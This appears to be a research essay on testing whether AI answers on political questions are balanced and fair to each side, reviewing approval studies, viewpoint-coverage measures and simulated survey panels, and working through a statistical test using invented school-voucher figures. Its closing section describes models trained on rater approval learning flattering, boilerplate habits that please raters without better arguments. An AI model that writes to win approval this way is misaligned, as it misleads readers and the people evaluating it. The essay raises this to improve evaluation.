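Each of the 200 questions got eight responses of up to 150 words, for a total of 1,600 responses. Five were default answers, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, which received only the question and brief instructions on length and formatting. GPT-5.4 also wrote one response arguing for the policy, one arguing against it and one balanced response.

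The researchers built each balanced response from the two one-sided texts, so each side had its own draft before the model tried to balance them. They told GPT-5.4 to shorten the texts into paragraphs of equal length, with a brief opening and closing around them. Half the balanced responses on each issue put the case for the policy first.

Participants gave their own position on four issues and read one response about each. They then said how far they agreed with seven statements, on a five-point scale. Five were about the response:

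- it summarised the issue well;
- the participant approved of it;
- it was biased against the participant's view;
- it was fair;
- it included the participant's view.

The other two covered whether the participant could trust the AI and would use it again. Each of the 7,434 participants gave seven ratings to each of four responses, for a total of 208,152 ratings. Only about 19 people, counting both sides, read each response, so the scores for individual responses are rough. The averages for one type of response on one issue are more precise because they come from about 186 readings.

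The main PARETO results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". In 2025, Stray proposed asking people whether an answer fairly represented their view "among others", and counting the percentage who said yes. The PARETO scores are averages instead, so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of people approved. If the five possible answers are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, then 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree".

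The researchers sorted people by their position on each issue, not by party. A Republican who opposed the death penalty counted as liberal on that issue. This made sense because most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others.

### What the two sides approved

| Response | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it won |
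|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |

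The balanced response won on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other response won on more than three. On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. School vouchers were among the easier issues, and the best responses reached 0.70 with both supporters and opponents.

Four of the five default answers got more approval from the liberal side. Grok's average was almost even, but only because it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. Its overall approval was also low, and it reached the frontier on only one issue. On vouchers, however, most default answers pleased supporters, the more conservative side, more than opponents.

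Approval was lower when the Reddit question was politically charged. This may be because answering a loaded question on its own terms concedes something to one side, while correcting the question sounds like siding with the other. Whatever the reason, a developer who tests a model only with neutral questions will probably overestimate how much people approve of its answers.

The balanced response had an unfair advantage because it was the only one the researchers designed to include both sides. GPT-5.4 also wrote the most liberal-leaning default answers. So the result is weak evidence of which company's model is most neutral. But it does suggest that a model can remove most of its lean with a simple procedure, arguing each side separately and then giving both equal space.

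### Did people recognise their own case?

The one-sided texts are more relevant to opposing cases than the balanced ones. GPT-5.4's default answers leaned liberal, but when it had to argue the conservative side, conservatives rated the result about as highly (0.74) as liberals rated the text written for their side (0.75).

This result is more encouraging than that of Carro and colleagues, who found that models were less persuasive in debates when they argued against their own stance. But an AI judge decided those debates, while people who already held the view gave the PARETO ratings. GPT-5.4 could write a case that conservatives endorse and still be worse at convincing anyone else.

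The ratings are close to an ideological Turing test like the one Brand and colleagues ran. The opposite side rated the texts only 0.47 or 0.48, so the texts weren't platitudes that everyone accepts.

The study has no pass mark. In Brand and colleagues' experiment, people rated genuine reasons from their own side between 0.58 and 0.83 on average, depending on the topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 could therefore be well above what real opponents of vouchers would give each other, or somewhat below it. PARETO contains no human-written cases to settle this. PARETO's participants also knew they were rating an AI, and some of those who disliked a response said they distrusted AI in general. The same text might have scored higher if a person had written it.

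*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) does compare AI answers with what people wrote. The researchers split people's free-form responses to a question into separate claims, then checked how many of those claims a model's answer covered. Unlike an approval score of 0.75, this method could show that an answer about vouchers had left out the teacher's reason, shared classrooms, if someone in the crowd had mentioned it. The researchers also found that models covered fewer claims once a user had revealed a belief, so a parent who says she likes vouchers may get a less complete account of the objections.

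### Approval without strength

None of the seven statements was about the quality of the arguments. The nearest evidence is in the comments participants had to write explaining what they liked or disliked about each response. The researchers used an AI model to sort these comments by reason. The figures below are for responses that a participant strongly disliked, meaning that the participant's seven ratings averaged 0.25 or less.

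| Complaint | Balanced responses | One-sided responses |
|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified | 45% | 39% |
| Generic or boilerplate talking points | 18% | 12% |
| No evidence or citations | 12% | 11% |
| Misrepresented the opposing view | 1% | 5% |

These readers complained far more often about thin arguments than about distorted ones. In Aikin and Casey's terms, GPT-5.4 seldom wrote a straw man but may quite often have written something closer to a weak man. This evidence is limited because participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced responses they read, or about 150 readings, and fewer than 30 people complained about boilerplate in that group.

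The praise is more worrying than the complaints. Among comments on balanced responses that participants liked, 88% praised the respectful tone and 66% the balance, but only 3% mentioned evidence. Evidently, people can approve of an answer that supports neither side with data or sources. Similarly, in an earlier finding reported by Stanford's business school, users put more trust in answers that contained words such as "complex" and "careful consideration". A model trained to maximise approval might learn to write like that instead of finding better arguments.

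The length limit also kept the arguments weak. The strongest case given earlier against vouchers takes about 160 words, which is more than the whole balanced response was allowed for its opening, both sides' arguments and its closing. PARETO therefore can't show whether people would approve more of a fuller case for their side, or how much the other side would mind.

### Objecting to the other side's presence

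People approved less of a balanced text than of one written for their own side. The average drop was about 0.06 on each side, or roughly 8%. But approval fell 26% among people on the conservative side of the abortion question and 14% among people on the liberal side of the police funding question.

The researchers attribute these large losses to disapproval of including the other side at all, noting that the balanced responses always gave each side a paragraph. Some comments support this explanation. One participant wrote about a balanced answer on vouchers, "There is no place for school vouchers, period," so a better case against vouchers would not have satisfied that reader.

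But an equal length limit can weaken one side more than the other, as with the two-sentence voucher cases. If an argument about when a human life begins to matter morally lost more than its rival when shortened, part of the 26% would reflect a fair complaint about a poor summary. The participants rated the response as a whole, so their scores don't show whether they objected to how their own view was described or to the inclusion of their opponents' view. Only the first objection would point to a fault in the opposing case. Asking opponents of abortion to rate only the paragraph written for their own side would help to tell the two apart.

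Asking people whether a text is fair doesn't solve the problem. Ratings of fairness fell by 2% or less, on average, between a text for the participant's own side and a balanced one, so people thought a text that left out their opponents was about as fair as one that included them. A newspaper that asked only its own subscribers whether its coverage of vouchers was fair could get excellent marks for a page with no opposing case, and it would learn of the omission only if it asked the other side as well.

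### How many sides are there?

The PARETO researchers gave every issue two sides. One of their questions was "Should the government impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights?" Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues asked Americans the same question in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025) and found six viewpoints.

They named their measure after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable, and it works like this:

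1. Each participant writes a short statement of their own view and votes on statements by others.
2. A computer program groups people who vote alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint.
3. Participants rate how well a model's answer represents their perspective, from 1 to 5.
4. The answer covers a viewpoint if the average rating in that group is at least 4, "mostly represented".
5. The score is the number of viewpoints covered divided by the number of viewpoints found.

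An answer about guns might satisfy only the people who want stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and those with a mixed position (about 5%). It would score 2/6, or 0.33, because it satisfies two of the six viewpoints. A weighted version of the score counts people instead of viewpoints and would give the same answer about 0.66.

Across 60 questions and 1,208 participants, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42 after adjusting for question difficulty. Taking the best answer from any of the eight for each viewpoint would raise coverage to only 0.69. These models are older than the ones in PARETO, but the stricter measure probably contributes as much to the low scores as the models do. A rating of 4 out of 5 corresponds to 0.75 on PARETO's scale. The balanced responses averaged 0.68 and 0.69, so they would fall short with both sides if the same threshold applied to approval.

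An average over a whole side can hide the people an answer leaves out. Suppose 80% of voucher opponents share the teacher's view and give an answer 0.8, while the other 20% are libertarians who give it 0.2. The average is 0.68, which looks like broad approval, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues would count two viewpoints and find that the answer covers only one.

Their method has the opposite weakness, because some of its viewpoints belong to very few people. Each question had about 60 raters, so a position held by 5% of them rests on the opinions of about three people. Political questions produced nearly ten groups on average, so an answer that argued properly for each group would be very long, and most readers wouldn't finish it.

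Covering many viewpoints may also conflict with seeming neutral, since a vague, centrist answer can look neutral while representing hardly anyone. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results for seven models with those of an earlier study of political slant. The models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted to users (a correlation of −0.41). For example, OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on the 15 political questions that the two studies shared, and users in the earlier study rated it the second most slanted model. With only seven models, however, the correlation could easily be chance.

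### Who decides what counts as a side?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no method can avoid this kind of choice. A moderate position is still a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even a rule that every view deserves a hearing depends on valuing tolerance, which not everyone does. They conclude that developers can only approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do so, from refusing to answer to offering the public many models with different biases.

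Maximum equal approval belongs with the approach that Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism, in which an answer presents every reasonable viewpoint. They see three problems with it: people disagree about which views are reasonable, long answers overwhelm readers, and equal treatment can create false balance. In their test, an AI model labelled GPT-4o's answers to 99.3% of questions about political opinions as pluralist. Those labels record only the kind of answer GPT-4o gave, while the approval scores in PARETO show how well an answer of that kind satisfies the people it describes.

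In Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), members of the same team asked for research on which of these approximations users value. PARETO partly answers that question by showing that most people like a text for their own side best but like a balanced one almost as much.

The PARETO researchers suggest using a group's size to decide whether its view counts as a side. If an answer has room for *k* positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population should get one. In an answer with room for five, for example, a group would need a fifth of the population. No official or company would then have to judge which ideas are respectable. The rule would have given the Klan a place in an answer for Anaheim in 1924, when its candidates won control of the council. The researchers accept something close to this, arguing that a view with that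 much support is no longer fringe and that suppressing it may turn its supporters against democracy. They would make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence.

Stray also lets the answer depend on who is asking. A model needn't add the case for a flat earth whenever someone mentions the earth's shape, but he thinks it should take that case seriously with a user who believes the earth is flat, in the hope that the evidence for a round earth will persuade them. His reason is respect for the people who hold a view, which doesn't require the views to be equally good.

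Approval also doesn't show that an answer is true. The political scientist Andrew Hall, who worked on the earlier study of slant, told Stanford GSB that an answer users see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that a correct answer may not seem neutral to them. The PARETO researchers mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions about values. But a case against vouchers soon involves factual claims, such as how much a school saves when a pupil leaves, and opponents of vouchers may approve of it even if it gets such a figure wrong.

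Some developers of AI tests therefore rely on experts instead. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), researchers interviewed senior experts and turned their editorial standards into a flowchart for judging whether an answer is approximately neutral. One standard allows an answer to present an issue as nuanced only if its content really is complex, and not as cover for a one-sided response. An expert who applied this standard might well reject a boilerplate answer that both sides had approved. But the expert couldn't say whether the teacher would recognise the case against vouchers as hers.

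## A worked test for an AI-written opposing case

Opponents of vouchers can say whether a text gives their reasons, but they are poor judges of whether it would convince anyone else. Undecided readers can show whether it is convincing, but they may not know what opponents think. A test of both faithfulness and strength therefore needs both groups. It could work like this:

1. Find opponents of vouchers and learn their main reasons.
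2. Ask them to write their own cases.
3. Have other opponents rate the human cases and the AI's case without knowing who wrote which.
4. List the main arguments in the human cases and check which ones the AI left out.
5. Show undecided readers the AI's cases for and against vouchers, then replace one of them with the best human case and see how far opinions move.

The proposition in this example is "The state should give every family school vouchers", and all the figures about vouchers are invented.

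### Finding opponents and collecting their cases

Suppose researchers recruit 200 American adults who reject the proposition. They ask for each person's position and main reason before showing any text, so the text can't influence the answers. Ninety people worry mainly about money for public schools. Another 50 want children of different backgrounds to share classrooms, 40 object to public money paying for religious teaching, and 20 fear state control of private schools.

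Opponents disagree with each other as well as with supporters. Someone who wants to keep inspectors out of private schools will dislike a text complaining that private schools escape inspection. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. Some people on the radical left reject the idea that a company's only social responsibility is to make profits for shareholders, because they think it leads to the exploitation of workers. Some on the radical right reject it because they want to protect national industry. There may be no single text that both groups would fully accept.

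Each of the 200 opponents then writes a case of up to 100 words. The AI gets the same request and the same limit, along with whatever standing instructions the product normally gives it. Suppose it answers:

> Vouchers take money from public schools, whose costs barely fall when a few pupils leave. Private schools can turn away children who are expensive or difficult to teach, so public schools end up with a harder job and less money. Taxpayers have no vote on how private schools spend public funds.

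### Rating the cases blind

Each person in a new group of opponents then reads one text and rates, on a five-point scale, how far they agree that "this text gives my reasons for opposing vouchers". The researchers convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They ask about reasons because opponents would also approve of a pleasant text that made no argument.

Raters may guess which text came from an AI. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology, where it was about seven times as common in 2026 as in 2019. Two readers who didn't know the researchers' hypotheses were more likely to think an AI had written a passage if it contained the phrase, but they couldn't tell papers by GPT models from papers published in 2019. An opponent who distrusts AI might mark a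 text down for such a phrase, whoever wrote it. Researchers can ask raters afterwards who they think wrote the text and check whether their guesses affected their scores.

Suppose 200 opponents rate a typical human case 0.72 on average, and another 200 rate the AI's case 0.68, a gap of −0.04. Before collecting any ratings, the researchers decided to allow a shortfall of up to 0.05, which is a fifth of one step on the five-point scale. When Brand and colleagues had people imitate their opponents, the imitations fell short of genuine reasons, converted to this scale, by about 0.04 on Brexit and roughly 0.1 on vaccines.

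Another 400 raters would have produced a slightly different gap, so the researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and *n* people rate each text, the interval is

gap ± 1.96 × 0.25 × √(2/*n*)

The AI's text passes if the whole interval lies above −0.05.

| Text | Raters per text | Gap | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | −0.04 | −0.089 to 0.009 | Not a pass |
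| Revised | 800 | −0.02 | −0.045 to 0.005 | Pass |

The researchers don't yet know whether the first text is faithful. It doesn't pass because its true shortfall could be as large as 0.089, but the interval also includes zero, so the ratings don't show that it is unfaithful either.

A more familiar rule would pass any text whose score isn't significantly different from the human one. The first text would pass under that rule, but so would much worse texts if there were few enough raters. With 20 raters per text, the interval extends 0.155 either side of the gap, so an AI case that scored 0.15 below the human one would still pass. Under the stricter rule, a small sample makes it harder to pass. With 200 raters per text, the AI's case has to score within about 0.001 of the human one. Statisticians call the stricter rule a non-inferiority test, and medical researchers use it to check that a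 new drug isn't much worse than an existing one.

The revised text would not have passed without both a better score and more raters. A gap of −0.04 would fail with 800 raters, because the interval would run from −0.065 to −0.016. A gap of −0.02 would fail with 200 raters, because the interval would run from −0.069 to 0.029. Even with 800 raters per text, a text whose true gap was −0.02 would pass only about two times in three.

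Researchers could save money by having each person rate both texts. If people's two ratings correlate at 0.5, 400 people would give the same precision as the 1,600 who rated one text each. But people who read both may compare the writing when they should be thinking about their own reasons. A real test should also use several human cases, since a single one could be unusually good or bad.

An average can hide a lower score from one group, as in the PARETO study. Suppose an AI case matched the human one except among the 10% of raters who fear state control, where it scored 0.20 lower. The overall gap would be −0.02, and the AI case would pass with 800 raters. The researchers should therefore report a separate result for each main group, and they will need more people from the small ones.

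### Checking for missing arguments

The researchers can't tell from a low rating what to fix, so they also count how many of the 200 opponents made each argument in their own cases.

| Argument against vouchers | Opponents who made it | In the AI's first text? |
|---|---|---|
| Public schools lose money | 68% | Yes |
| Private schools choose their pupils | 44% | Yes |
| Children of different backgrounds should learn together | 31% | No |
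| Public money shouldn't pay for religious teaching | 26% | No |
| Billionaires fund the voucher campaign | 22% | No |
| State money will bring state control | 12% | No |

If the researchers require every argument that at least 20% of opponents made, the AI's text is missing three. Two of them, about shared classrooms and religious teaching, clearly belong in the text, and the revised version includes them. The third, about billionaires, is popular but bad. Leaving it out is a fault only if the heading promises opponents' own reasons, so the researchers have to choose the heading first.

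Two hundred ordinary opponents may also miss a good argument that specialists know. Editors' lists of arguments can help. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how readily AI models change position when given arguments, took its issues and arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. If an argument appears on such a list but in none of the 200 cases, the researchers could ask opponents whether they accept it. They might, because people don't always think of their best reasons when asked.

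### Testing strength by substitution

The revised text now passes on faithfulness, but it may still be weak, because opponents can recognise a weak case as their own. The test measures strength by comparing each AI case with the best human case for the same side.

The researchers first ask a separate group of undecided readers to pick the most convincing human-written case on each side. Suppose the winner against vouchers is a former school budget officer's version of the budget argument. Undecided readers in four new groups then each read one case for vouchers and one against, in random order, and rate their support for vouchers from 0 to 100.

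| Case for vouchers | Case against vouchers | Average support for vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 58 |
| AI | Best human | 49 |
| Best human | AI | 59 |
| Best human | Best human | 50 |

Replacing the AI's case against vouchers with the human one lowers readers' support by 9 points, from 58 to 49. Replacing the AI's case for vouchers raises it by only 1 point, from 58 to 59. Compared with the human case for each side, the AI's case against vouchers was therefore 8 points weaker than its case for them. The last row shows the same difference, with support 8 points lower when both cases are human than when both are the AI's.

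The test doesn't depend on whether vouchers are a good policy. If the evidence favours vouchers, readers may end up supporting them whichever texts they see, but a better case against should still shift their views somewhat. The method would also catch an AI that writes equally weak cases for both sides, which Anthropic's paired-prompt test can miss. Here, the sign would have been both replacements moving readers 9 points.

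With 400 readers in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval around the 8-point difference runs from about 4.5 to 11.5. The researchers could require each AI case to come within, say, 3 points of the best human one. They would have to check the facts in every text first, because otherwise the best human case could owe its score to an invented statistic.

Substitution still measures persuasion, and a moving story can persuade readers better than a sound argument. In debate experiments, Carro and colleagues showed that the argument judged more persuasive can also be judged lower in quality. An education economist could compare the same pairs of texts for quality. If the economist preferred the AI's case and readers preferred the human one, the researchers would at least know that something other than the reasoning gave the human writer the advantage.

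### Can AI models stand in for the opponents?

Recruiting thousands of people is slow, so developers will be tempted to tell a model "You oppose school vouchers" and ask it for the ratings instead. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) tested a similar shortcut. First, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Three models then rated the same headlines, each time given a short description of one participant that included the person's politics.

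People rated headlines that favoured their own side about half a point higher than headlines that favoured the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of this gap, and Google's small Gemma 2 9B reproduced 36%. Meta's smaller Llama 3.2 3B showed no sensitivity to politics, so its imaginary opponents and supporters of vouchers might give a case against vouchers the same rating. If Gemma shrank the difference between two texts as much as it did the gap between headlines, a real shortfall of 0.10 would be measured as 0.036, within the allowed 0.05. GPT-5.2's result is much more encouraging, but judging whether a headline is accurate is a different task from recognising one's own reasons in an argument.

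Models also tend to portray members of a group as too alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders wrote when imitating the group than to what its members wrote. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than people's. When the researchers raised the setting that makes GPT-4's output more random, its answers became incoherent before they became as varied as human ones.

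Wang and colleagues blame the training. Much of the online text that mentions a group is written by outsiders, and training rewards a model for producing the most likely answer, which hides differences within the group. This would be a serious problem for the voucher test, because if a model leaves shared classrooms out of its case because its picture of opponents comes from outsiders, the imaginary opponents it plays probably won't point out the omission.

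Those models date from 2023 and the groups weren't political, but newer models have a similar problem with political groups. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had models answer American surveys as particular Democrats, Republicans and independents. On one survey, covering subjects such as climate and taxes, the gap between the parties was 2.23 times as large for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol as for people. The spread of answers within each party was only 0.41 times the human spread. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports the same kind of caricature. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

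GPT-5.2's simulated partisans were slightly too similar when rating headlines, while GPT-6.1-Sol's were far too different when stating opinions. Both results can be right because the tasks and models differ, but a developer couldn't know in advance whether a simulated panel would understate or exaggerate partisan differences.

Too little variety also makes a simulated panel look more precise than it is. At 0.41 of the human spread, the standard deviation in the voucher test would fall from 0.25 to about 0.10. With 200 simulated raters per text, a gap of −0.02 would then have an interval of about −0.04 to 0.00, and the text would pass. It wouldn't pass with the same gap from 200 real opponents. A developer could add thousands more simulated raters at little cost, which would narrow the interval further without correcting any error in the gap.

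Bang and colleagues found that telling a model to be more diverse, or giving its characters life stories, mostly made the answers more random, so the same simulated person often answered differently when asked again. Giving each character a fixed set of values and fixed departures from the party line worked better, though it helped GPT-6.1-Sol only partly. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports more encouraging results, because the models it tested preserved more variety than a standard statistical method did. It still concludes that the models aren't accurate enough to replace a survey, and suggests combining them with smaller human samples.

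Simulated opponents may be most useful for weeding out bad drafts. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area and predict the answers to 22 survey questions before anyone had asked them. The model was good at ranking the questions by their average answer (a correlation of 0.71) and by how far city residents differed from county residents (0.88). It couldn't rank them by how far conservatives differed from liberals (0.08). This is only weak evidence against the model, because most of the questions were about everyday local matters, and two random halves of the human sample agreed only weakly on the same ranking (0.35). But the voucher test depends on political differences, so only real opponents should decide whether a text passes.

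### Can they stand in for undecided readers?

The evidence is worse for the substitution test, in which the stand-in has to react to arguments as a person would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say which replies changed their minds. Eight models judged whether each reply had worked, across 3,016 successful replies and the same number of unsuccessful ones. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Predicting a stranger's reaction is hard for anyone, so some of these errors may not be specific to AI.

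The models also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material. An AI reader might therefore undervalue a human-written case because it raises a point that the AI-written case missed. Using several models wouldn't necessarily help, because they agreed with each other considerably more than with people.

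Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in a controlled experiment, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK to read Reddit comments on three topics, including a universal basic income, and rank them by how convincing they were. None of the six models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, could predict these rankings. When the researchers told the models what each person had thought beforehand, most models showed no consistent bias in predicting what that person thought afterwards. But the substitution test requires knowing which of two texts works better, which the models couldn't predict. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested couldn't reliably tell strong arguments from weak ones.

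An AI reader may also favour one political style. Elbouanani and colleagues had Qwen and Llama models debate simulated users with different politics. The models accepted arguments from left-wing users 13.6 percentage points more often than arguments from right-wing users, even after the researchers adjusted for which position the user defended. If such a model judged the test, a case against vouchers based on inequality could beat an equally good one based on state control.

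### Definitions for coders and prompts

An easier check might be to train a few people to spot straw men. Zamaraeva and colleagues tried this with sentences of the form "we do X rather than Y". Coders had to mark Y as a straw man if no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend it. One example in the instructions was tuning a system on its own test data, which would be cheating. This definition is closer to a hollow man than to the textbook straw man, because it concerns positions that nobody holds.

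Four coders read the same 151 sentences and found 42, 40, 12 and 7 straw men. Agreement between pairs of coders ranged from 0.10 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-6 models did no better. Their agreement with one of the human coders was 0.14 to 0.17 when they were given only the definition of a straw man, and 0.27 when they were also given examples coded by people.

Annotators often agree poorly in this kind of work. *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a collection of news comments containing fallacies, reports that annotators sometimes found a different fallacy from the one the writer intended. Discussion seems to help. For *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), two experts went through five rounds of labelling and discussion, and reached agreement of 0.62 on where the fallacies were and 0.54 on which kind they were. That is respectable for 20 types of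 fallacy, but it took a lot of work, and the discussions may simply have led the experts to share a view.

Zamaraeva's coders had to guess what other people in their field would defend, but researchers running the voucher test can ask opponents directly. If an AI writes that opponents believe children belong to the state, the researchers can show that statement to 200 opponents and count how many accept it. They would still have to agree on what counts as a separate claim.

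Elbouanani and colleagues tried to prevent the fault through the prompt. They needed arguments for and against 62 political propositions from five points of view, from radical left to radical right, including unusual combinations such as a left-wing argument against a tax increase. They instructed GPT-5.6 Sol that a surprising combination "must use a genuine argument from the assigned tradition" and must not borrow another group's usual reasoning. They also required three different reasons from each point of view.

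Five annotators then read 100 of the arguments without knowing which point of view the model had been assigned, and identified it correctly 92% of the time. This shows that the prompt produced distinct arguments, but not that they were faithful, because the annotators were members of the research team and a stereotype is easy to recognise. A similar prompt for vouchers could ask for separate arguments from a libertarian, a member of a religious minority and a public-school teacher. That would probably produce a better first draft, which real opponents could rate.

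### Who should rate the text?

The wording of the proposition decides whether some borderline people belong on the panel. A person who would give vouchers only to poor families rejects "vouchers for every family" and belongs on the panel, but would not belong if the proposition were "The state should give vouchers to poor families". Other people oppose vouchers only mildly and would accept almost any text, which makes the test too easy. Researchers can ask panelists how strongly they oppose vouchers and report the committed opponents' results separately.

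A company that wants to pass the test could recruit the opponents who are easiest to please, so it should publish its recruitment rule beforehand. It could also let a group that campaigns against vouchers inspect the rule. The group shouldn't choose the raters, because it may want the public to hear only its preferred reasons.

Some positions have too few holders for the test to be precise. Suppose researchers can find only 40 people who oppose vouchers because they think the state should have no role in education at all. Even if all 40 rate both texts, and their ratings correlate at 0.5, the interval extends about 0.077 either side of the gap. The AI's case would have to score nearly 0.03 higher than the human one to pass. It would be better to report that the test was inconclusive and ask some of the 40 to correct the text, since their corrections might be more useful than a score. Loosening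 the pass mark until the text passes would make the result meaningless.

### Flattery, false claims and training to the test

Opponents may give high marks to a text that praises them. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people rating AI answers tend to prefer those that match their views. The researchers can check for this by adding a decoy that calls opponents of vouchers caring and well informed but gives none of their reasons. If the decoy scores as well as the real cases, the ratings aren't measuring faithfulness, and the researchers need a better question.

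False claims are harder to deal with. Suppose many opponents wrongly believe that vouchers have closed half the public schools in a neighbouring state. A human case that repeats the claim may outscore an honest AI case that omits it. Removing false claims from every text before the ratings would stop the AI from losing marks for being accurate. But if the false belief is one of the main reasons people oppose vouchers, an account of their reasons should mention it and say it is wrong. Some opponents will mark that down, and the researchers should accept the lower score.

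A developer could also keep revising a text until the panel passes it. A text whose true shortfall is exactly 0.05 has a 2.5% chance of passing a given test by luck. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. The developer should use new raters each time, limit the number of attempts in advance, and publish how many attempts it made.

Training a model on the panel's ratings would be worse, because the model could learn habits that please raters without improving its arguments. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that this is how "rather than" became so common. In two sets of human ratings used to train models, answers containing the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of being preferred, after adjusting for length. Yet about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed a given reader. People who rate one answer at a time don't see the effect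 of a model writing the same way everywhere. Keeping the test panel's ratings out of training would help. The substitution test would also help, because flattering opponents of vouchers does little to persuade other readers.

### Questions nobody has tested

At the $12 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid, testing 1,600 opponents for five minutes each would cost $1,600, and testing 1,600 undecided readers for ten minutes each would cost $3,200, before any recruitment fees. A newspaper or AI company could afford that for an answer that millions of people will read, but it can't recruit 3,200 people every time a parent asks about a voucher bill in her state.

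A developer could instead test the model on a random sample of the questions people actually ask. It could also give the model the lists of arguments collected from opponents on common topics, so that an answer about one state's bill at least starts from reasons real people gave. An automatic check could compare the answer with the list and trigger a new draft if a main argument is missing. The model might still apply an argument badly to the details of the bill, and a new issue would have no list.

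The parent would then read a case that no opponent of vouchers had rated. The developer could tell her how often the model's cases passed on similar questions, but not whether this one would pass.
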